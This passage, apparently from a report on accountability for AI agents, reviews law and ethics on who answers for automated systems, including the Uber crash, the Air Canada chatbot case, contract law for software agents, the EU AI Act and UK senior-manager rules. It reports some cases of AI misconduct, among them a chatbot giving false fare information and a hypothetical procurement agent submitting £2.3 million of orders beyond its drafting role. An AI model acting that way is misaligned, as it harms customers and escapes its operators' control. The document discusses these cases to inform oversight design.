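The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had assessed risks badly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of this complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise still used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate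 safety division and no formal safety plan.

The law treated the company and the operator differently. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) wrote that the legal process had considered her negligent and liable, but at that point she had only been charged. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation. The NTSB identified a "probable cause" of the crash, but it does not assign fault or legal liability. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle officials.

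The operator could have done her job, and she could fairly answer for looking at her phone instead. The case therefore does not fully fit the label "moral crumple zone" that commentators often give it. Only Uber could answer for relying on one person to keep watching a machine that rarely required her to step in, and for disabling the automatic brakes that might have covered for a lapse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also hold Arizona's authorities responsible, because they had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

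### Who can fairly answer

These cases suggest a test. A person can fairly answer for something a system does if that person had all of the following:

1. Knowledge of what the system does, how it tends to fail, and what is happening in the case at hand, or a reasonable chance to find out.
2. Authority to change or stop the system without needing permission from someone else.
3. Means to do so, such as a working stop control or access to the settings.
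4. Time to use them before the harm becomes permanent.
5. Acceptance of the role, which includes knowing that others will expect an explanation.

The knowledge requirement comes from Matthias's conditions for responsibility. His control requirement is divided here into authority, means and time, because a person can have one without the others. A clerk may have a stop button but need a manager's approval to press it, while a director may have the authority to stop the agent but not know how. The acceptance requirement comes from the tracing condition.

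Two of the conditions, knowledge and acceptance, are open to abuse. An executive could avoid knowing about errors by refusing to read the error reports, so a reasonable chance to find out is enough to meet the knowledge condition. Acceptance could become a formality if frightened employees sign whatever the company gives them. A signature cannot make up for a lack of time or authority, and a person who lacks either should be able to refuse the role.

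The payments clerk fails the test for a wrong payment. The clerk sees only the flagged payments, cannot change the agent's limits, and always finishes checking too late to stop the payment. The clerk has agreed to check flags, not to answer for the agent. It would be unfair to ask the clerk why the money went out, though it would be fair to ask why a check took an hour or why the clerk didn't report a known error.

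The answer changes if the company holds flagged payments for an hour and lets the clerk cancel them. A clerk who then approves an obviously wrong invoice can fairly answer for that mistake. But if too many flags arrive together for the clerk to check within the hour, the person who set the length of the hold should explain the result. The test therefore has to be applied to each outcome, because the same clerk can pass it for one payment and fail it for the next.

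### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that people already live with harm for which nobody is culpable. For example, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. On their view, society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. If it does both and keeps the tolerated failure rate as low as technologically feasible, they see no moral problem if nobody is culpable for the remaining accidents.

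Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they point out that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while the argument over AI is largely about what those standards should be. Assuming that reasonable precautions exist therefore comes close to assuming what is in dispute. They also worry that a limit defined by technical feasibility leaves engineers to decide how much risk other people should bear.

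Other writers deny the gap for different reasons. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that AI systems are not fitting targets for attitudes such as anger and resentment, and so leave our practices of holding people responsible intact. Baum and colleagues think the more likely problem is too many responsible parties. They write that responsibility is "not a pie", so a vendor whose software ignored the rules and the customer who set those rules can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

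The sceptics are persuasive about blame. If a company weighs the cost of better checks and decides to accept two wrong payments a day, nobody need be culpable for tomorrow's two. But this defence requires someone to have made that decision. A company that never considered the matter cannot claim it took reasonable precautions, and the auditors still have nobody to ask, so there is a gap in practice whether or not there is one in principle.

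### One owner, several, or the company

Naming one accountable owner is only one way to fill this accountability gap. Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation to account as a unit, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution.

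Corporate accountability suits outsiders best. A supplier who is owed money should not have to find out who configured the agent. It is less effective inside the company, which can pay for each mistake out of revenue without changing anything. Bovens considers collective accountability unfair except in small bodies such as cabinets, because it ignores the difference between the director who ordered a fraud and the statistician who only processed the data. He considers individual accountability the most morally adequate. But somebody must first work out who contributed what, and for the duplicate invoice that could take more time than £2,000 justifies.

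Naming an owner is a version of starting at the top. The main argument for it is that auditors know whom to ask and the owner knows they will ask, so at least one person has a reason to look for problems such as duplicates before they occur. Bovens objects that under this approach the person in charge may suffer for what others did. The company can meet much of that objection by always requiring the owner to explain what happened, even if the owner was not at fault, while basing any penalty on what each person did. Baum and colleagues call this kind of duty to explain strict moral answerability.

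Sharing the role can also work. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes shared responsibility for opaque medical systems, which makes sense where no single person has all the relevant knowledge. The danger is that two owners each assume the other is checking for duplicates. An organisation that divides the role therefore needs to write down who answers for what. Some laws limit its choice by placing duties on senior managers personally.

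Naming an owner is enough only if the person already meets the five conditions. Suppose the head of payments can set the agent's limits, but only the IT department sees its error figures. The company has to give her those figures before it names her as the agent's owner. Otherwise, it only moves the crumple zone from the clerk to her.

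## When the system's actions create obligations to outsiders

A supplier can claim against the payments company without knowing who owns the agent, or whether anyone does. McDonough's third signal concerns systems whose actions affect outsiders by creating obligations, sending communications or having legal consequences. Software cannot own money or be sued, so the legal effects of its actions must fall on a person or an organisation. An outsider can bring a claim in contract, negligence or product liability, and has to prove something different in each case.

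### How software can bind the company that runs it

Suppose the company lets its agent order office furniture as well as pay for it. The agent sends a supplier an order for 100 chairs, the supplier's own software accepts it, and no person on either side sees the exchange. The company must still pay for the chairs. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts generally judge both by how they would look to a reasonable person on the other side.
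2. The company showed its intention to make such contracts when it set up the agent and put it to work.
3. The order counts as the company's own, because the agent has no legal personality.
4. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms and what happens if either side breaks them.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, covers much of this. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The term "electronic agent" covers simple ordering software as well as AI, so the rule applies regardless of how capable the agent is.

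The Act makes it easier to undo a person's mistake than a software agent's. Someone who mistypes an order on a company's website can cancel it if the site gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. A company whose software agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 cannot use this rule. Unless the two sides had agreed on a checking procedure that would have caught the error, the company must rely on its contract and the general law of mistake.

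The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. The text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. Its actions are attributed to whomever the parties agreed on or, if there was no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action, and cannot disown it merely because it was unexpected.

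Attribution is only the first step towards liability. It establishes that the order for 1,000 chairs was the company's, and other law determines whether the company must pay for them.

A payment usually ends an obligation instead of creating one. If the agent pays a £2,000 invoice twice, the supplier would normally have to return the second payment, because it has gained at the company's expense with no right to the money. Payments the agent fails to make are a greater risk to outsiders. If the agent wrongly rejects a genuine invoice, the company is in breach of contract, and under the model law it cannot use the software as an excuse.

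### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The law of mistake sometimes releases a party from a contract, typically when the other side knew that party had misunderstood a term. This test is hard to apply when neither side's staff knew that a contract was being made. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed those offers, so the program lost access to outside prices. The exchange gradually ran short of offers. Six days later, its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

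That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a separate risk statement saying it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the court found that it had no contractual right to do so. The majority also rejected Quoine's defence of mistake, holding that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. It added that even if the mistake had been about the terms, B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge of it.

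The majority decided what B2C2 knew by looking at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the software up to the trades. The programmer, a director of B2C2, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. There was no evidence that he had planned to exploit other people's errors or had learned of the fault before the trades.

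Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2 had noticed this, since its director emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and thought people who use them should not have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

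The majority's approach suits software whose programmer chose each response in advance, and the court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. An agent built on a language model may respond in ways that nobody specifically programmed. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case. UNCITRAL considered writing a rule on this but left the question to judges. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because nobody has to reconstruct what a programmer foresaw.

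The model law's optional article on unexpected actions offers the company similar protection. The other party cannot rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A supplier who receives an order for 10,000 chairs from a firm with 50 employees should probably ask before delivering. An order for 150 chairs instead of 100 would look normal, and the company would have to pay.

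Under *Quoine*, what an agent's human monitors learn before a contract is formed can also affect whether the contract is open to challenge. Suppose the clerk notices that a supplier's website is mistakenly offering chairs for a penny, and lets the agent keep buying to profit from the error. Under the majority's reasoning, the supplier could use the clerk's knowledge to challenge the later purchases. But the company would still be bound by a bad order of its own that the clerk failed to notice.

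### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

An agent can cost its operator money without making a contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction within days, and spent months trying to get it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

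In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the chatbot's false information as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, and would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

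Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not provide them. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

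The decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared airline might have had a defence in its contract. The chatbot could only give answers, but the same reasoning would apply to a payments agent that writes to tell a supplier its money will arrive on Friday. The sum was small, but the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers with similar losses would cost about C$650,000.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening software sold by Workday had discriminated against him in more than 100 applications. In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case proceed, reasoning that the company itself could legally count as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. The court had not yet decided whether anyone had discriminated, but the ruling shows that when a customer hands a decision to a vendor's system, the vendor can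 face claims as well as the customer.

### Careless supervision

Outsiders who have no contract with the company may still be able to sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. In common law countries, an employer is normally liable if an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised the employee well. Because software isn't an employee and cannot be careless, a person harmed by an AI agent has to show that the company, or someone working for it, was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent.

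To decide what care is reasonable, American courts often use a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the payments agent emails confirmations to suppliers, and automatically checking the recipients' addresses would cost £1,000 a year. Without the check, there is a 5% chance each year that a supplier's bank details reach a fraudster, who steals £50,000. The expected loss is £2,500 a year, so on this formula the company should pay for the check. The supplier might still lose in court, because many common law courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case, is an established exception.

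The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula fails when the precaution is human oversight of a system that people cannot check. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that no doctor can see, verifying its findings takes effectively infinite effort. Even when verification is impossible, a court can consider other precautions. The payments company would need almost six clerks to review every payment, but an automatic search for duplicates costs little. An agent being hard to monitor is therefore a poor excuse for not limiting what it can do.

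Htin proposes that a company should be negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can realistically do, or without training them for the system's failures. A developer would have to show that it had followed a recognised technical standard, and both would have to keep monitoring the system and report failures. This is not current law, but ordinary negligence law already allows a similar argument. A company that relied on a clerk who needs 21 minutes to stop a payment that takes seconds would struggle to argue that its supervision was reasonable. The clerk's presence might count against the company, since it shows the company had recognised the risk.

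Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from the decision to let an agent act without prior human review. They are right that a nominal power to intervene is not enough, but their claim that the law is not built for delegation to machines is too broad, since contract law has accommodated automated orders for decades. Cases are harder when an outsider has to trace harm through several models, tools and data sources to somebody's carelessness.

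### California removes one defence

California dealt with part of this problem in Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes an excuse without creating a new ground for suing, so the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, as the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) shows. If the payments agent's vendor had weakened its checks in an update, a company sued in California could argue that the vendor was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the result. It could not argue that nobody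 is liable because the agent acted by itself.

### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability can spare an injured person from having to prove carelessness. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for the harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

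An EU directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by the same date. Not all are ready. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although its consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant may therefore have to rely on older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

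The directive would do little for the victims of a payments agent. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data they do not use for work, but it does not cover a supplier's lost income or the company's £2,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that businesses selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes clients bear losses from its AI agent.

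A company that only uses a vendor's agent is not normally its manufacturer, but it can become one if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the vendor's control. Januschewsky notes that manufacturers can also be liable after the sale for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the software.

Complex software makes it hard to prove what went wrong, so the directive includes presumptions. Htin writes that a court must presume the causal link if the technology makes that link excessively difficult to explain. But the claimant must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

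The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Such claims therefore depend mostly on each country's own law. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) includes a discussion with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in late October over reviving the rules.

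### What contracts and insurance can shift

A company that has to compensate an outsider may be able to recover some losses from its vendor, if their contract includes an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses), and others from its insurer. Neither arrangement changes the outsider's claim, so a supplier who never agreed to the vendor's terms can still demand payment from the company, which then has to pursue the vendor. UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims between a system's user and its vendor to other law.

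Loop's *HAL · Human-Accountable-for-the-Loop* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent makes an error in a regulatory filing and the vendor contract does not mention actions by AI. The firm, the vendor and the company that installed the agent argue for months over who should bear the cost, while the regulator holds the firm responsible.

Even a clear promise may be worth little, because software vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the payments company pays £60,000 a year for its agent, that cap would cover 15 days of wrong payments at £4,000 a day. Vendors also commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost business, and an indemnity is useless if the vendor is insolvent.

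Contracts cannot exclude every kind of liability. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Many legal systems also restrict insurance against fines.

Insurance can also reward prevention. Htin suggests that insurers, who see claims from many firms, can notice patterns that one firm would miss, and can charge less to firms that take precautions. A company then has a reason to add a check if the check costs less than it saves in premiums. But a company's existing policies may not cover an agent. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

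A company can protect itself further by agreeing terms with the people its agent deals with. Quoine might have won if its contract with users had clearly allowed it to cancel trades at absurd prices. Two law professors are drafting standard terms of this kind for the European Law Institute (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). The institute had not approved their May 2026 working draft. Such terms help only with outsiders who have accepted them.

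### Drafting an order and submitting one

The same page from Loop describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose job was to draft purchase orders. Nobody had restricted its connection to the ordering system, so it could also submit them, and it committed the company to £2.3 million before anyone noticed.

If an agent drafts an order for 1,000 chairs instead of 100, a buyer can correct the number before sending the order. Once the agent submits the order and the supplier accepts, the company must get the supplier's consent to change it or pay damages for backing out. The supplier cannot see that the company meant the agent only to draft orders, so this signal depends on what the agent is able to send, whatever its assigned task.

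The law of mistake would offer limited protection. A single £2.3 million order from a customer who usually spends £2,000 might look so odd that the supplier should have asked about it. But the agent could reach the same total with 1,150 orders of £2,000 each, spread over many suppliers, none of which would have reason to be suspicious. Only someone who can see or limit the agent's total spending can prevent this.

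None of the contract, negligence or product liability rules described here requires the company to name an accountable owner. The company is liable to its suppliers with or without one, and naming an owner does not transfer that liability to them. Apart from special rules such as those in the EU AI Act and financial regulation, the law gives the company only an incentive to name an owner, because it must pay for mistakes that an owner might have prevented.

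Naming an owner can create evidence against the company. If the owner receives monthly error figures and does nothing, a claimant can use that record to prove the company knew of the risk. Not naming an owner for this reason would usually be a mistake, since negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. An owner's records can also help the defence if they show that she considered a precaution and had a sound reason to reject it.

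Like irreversibility, contact with outsiders is too common to justify escalation by itself, since a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours will rarely do much harm. Escalation is much easier to justify when an agent can commit the company to large or numerous obligations before anyone sees them. The company could then stop the agent from submitting orders or cap their total value. It could also agree with its suppliers that it may cancel any automated order within a day, so that a clerk has more than a few seconds to catch a mistake. It would have to negotiate this term before the agent places its first order.

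## Laws that require a competent or named person

Contract and negligence law leave the payments company free to choose who supervises its agent. Some other laws require organisations to involve particular people. Some of these require only a person who can monitor the system and stop it. Others require an overseer with suitable training and authority, or someone who takes a real part in each decision. A few require a named individual who answers to a regulator, which is the closest the law comes to accountable control.

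### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The oversight duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I), and AI used in sensitive areas (Annex III). The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

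Paying invoices is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify finance and accounting agents as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. The payments agent would therefore not be subject to the duties for high-risk systems even in the EU, although it pays out £800,000 a day. Those duties would apply if the company also let it decide which self-employed customers could buy on credit. The Act requires human oversight to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the company's own money.

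The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, no organisation has to comply with the Act's oversight duties yet.

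A system already in use before the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

A lighter duty applies to almost every organisation that uses AI, and would apply to the payments company if it operated in the EU. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

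### What Articles 14 and 26 ask for

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system in a safe state.

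*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that these powers go well beyond having a person present. It also reports that the Commission took the same position in its 2026 draft guidelines, under which a system does not stop being high-risk because an organisation adds a person who cannot in fact overturn its output.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

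The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend it and inform the authorities.

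Article 26 requires a competent overseer, who may or may not be an accountable owner. An organisation could satisfy it with a rota of well-trained clerks who have a working stop button. The organisation need not give their names to a regulator, and the article does not make any of them answer for the system's results. Its most useful requirement is that overseers have authority. A clerk who needs a manager's permission before pausing an agent probably lacks that authority.

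Scholars disagree about how much deployers must do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers must design oversight measures and explain them, but that deployers have no clear duty to put them into practice. Baum and colleagues think the Act makes providers responsible for design and deployers responsible for organisation. Their reading fits the text better, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and refers to them "implementing the human oversight measures". But if those instructions are vague, it is unclear what the deployer must do.

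Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find a similar imbalance in how the Act treats automation bias, since it focuses on providers, and they expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Even if a regulator confirms that a clerk was warned about relying on the machine, it can hardly check whether the clerk remembered the warning when busy.

### Why agents fit the Act badly

The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent may have dozens of purposes. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them, but it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The July amendments added "Agentic AI" to the Act in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the code creates no oversight duties for agents.

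*Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of a legal agent that analyses leases. If somebody uses it during a lawsuit, it may do something close to evaluating evidence for a court, which could make it high-risk. The same article cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers settled the final text, and it covered AI in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to the problem with agents.

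Even when the classification is clear, Article 14 assumes that people can follow what a system is doing and then halt or reverse it. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this assumption naive. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. The company could safely halt its payments agent at almost any moment, because one invoice rarely depends on the next, but it could not reverse the payments already made. An agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database may have no safe state to halt in.

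*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". The wording requires less than that. Nannini and colleagues argue that the need for approval depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. Reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. In such cases they call for confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust.

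They also suggest a way to keep these confirmations from stalling the agent. The software would work out which later steps depend on the action awaiting approval, hold only those, and continue with the rest. If the payments agent needed approval to change one supplier's bank details, it would hold payments to that supplier but keep paying the others. This works well for unrelated invoices but would save little time when every step depends on the one before.

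Baum and colleagues try to fit the Act to agents by arguing that rules set in advance can count as oversight under Article 14. Records of what the agent did and why would help people understand and monitor it. Clearly stated rules would help them interpret its output. Being able to revise those rules, along with triggers that automatically hand a case to a person, would help them override and stop the agent.

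The argument is persuasive, but Article 14 also requires a way to intervene while the system is running. A daily spending cap therefore can't replace a stop button, and Baum and colleagues present their approach as a complement to live intervention. They leave open whether a deployer that writes its own rules for an agent might thereby substantially modify it and take on the provider's duties.

### Taking part in the decision

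Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing, without a person taking a real part, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the individual, a law authorises it, or the individual has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the individual obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

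Organisations cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee press "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice took this further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant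 an explanation, and the lender could not have provided one.

The judgment matters for agents because they often prepare a decision that a person then signs. The test is how far the person relies on the agent's work, whatever their formal role. The court did not say how strong that reliance has to be.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the restriction on solely automated decisions, which it defines as those taken with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about particular cases.

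Since these rules took effect in February 2026, British organisations have been freer to automate significant decisions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

Most of the suppliers the payments agent pays are companies, which these rules do not protect. But a self-employed plumber is an individual, and wrongly refusing her £2,000 invoice might affect her significantly. If it did, she could ask for a person to review the refusal. The law would not require the company using the agent to name a person responsible for the other 399 payments the agent handled that day.

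Data protection law makes organisations responsible for the AI agents they deploy when personal data is involved. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation remains legally responsible for an agent it deploys, even when the agent acts autonomously.

### Senior managers in British finance

Financial regulation provides the clearest legal model of accountable control. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers personally responsible, because decisions had passed through so many committees and departments. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other regulated financial firms by the end of 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime.

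A firm must get a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior management role. It also submits a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business that person manages. Banks and larger firms must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that any gaps are visible. If a bank ran the payments agent, the regulator could look up who was responsible for payment operations before anything went wrong.

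That person is not automatically to blame for every failure. Under the statutory duty of responsibility, the regulator has to show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

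Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but in May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks, it moved the burden of proof to the regulators. FCA guidance on reasonable steps includes what the manager knew or should have known, how she delegated work, and whether she acted once a problem appeared. Two wrong payments a day might not break any rule, but if the bank's controls were inadequate, a manager who had received the agent's error figures every month and never asked about them would find it hard to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

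The regulators can fine a manager, criticise her publicly, restrict or withdraw her approval, or ban her from the industry. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over TSB's 2018 move to a new computer system. Failures after the move affected a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and the regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. Abarca was responsible for the bank's arrangements with the technology supplier, and the PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed them adequately. Among other things, he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who relies on a vendor's promises about an agent runs a similar risk.

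The regime also makes some people below senior management answer for a trading firm's algorithms. Firms must certify every year that staff in certain roles are fit to perform them. The FCA's list of these staff includes people who approve the use of trading algorithms or have significant responsibility for monitoring whether the algorithms comply with the rules.

The regime does well on acceptance, one of the conditions for fairly answering for a system, because nobody becomes a senior manager without applying for approval. It also gives managers a strong reason to insist on the authority and information they need. It cannot give them time, but the reasonable-steps test partly makes up for this because it covers what they did before the failure. The payments company in the running example is not a financial firm, so the regime does not bind it.

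### Breeden's argument about humans in the loop

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, questioned in June 2026 whether existing rules would cope with agents. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she expected the financial system to become more autonomous, with agents buying goods for consumers and carrying out trading strategies. She argued that regulators did not design their frameworks for this, and that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She thought more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary.

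She thought the main difficulties with payments were how customers authorise an agent to make several transactions and who is liable for the wrong ones. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt. She also raised the possibility of emergency switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

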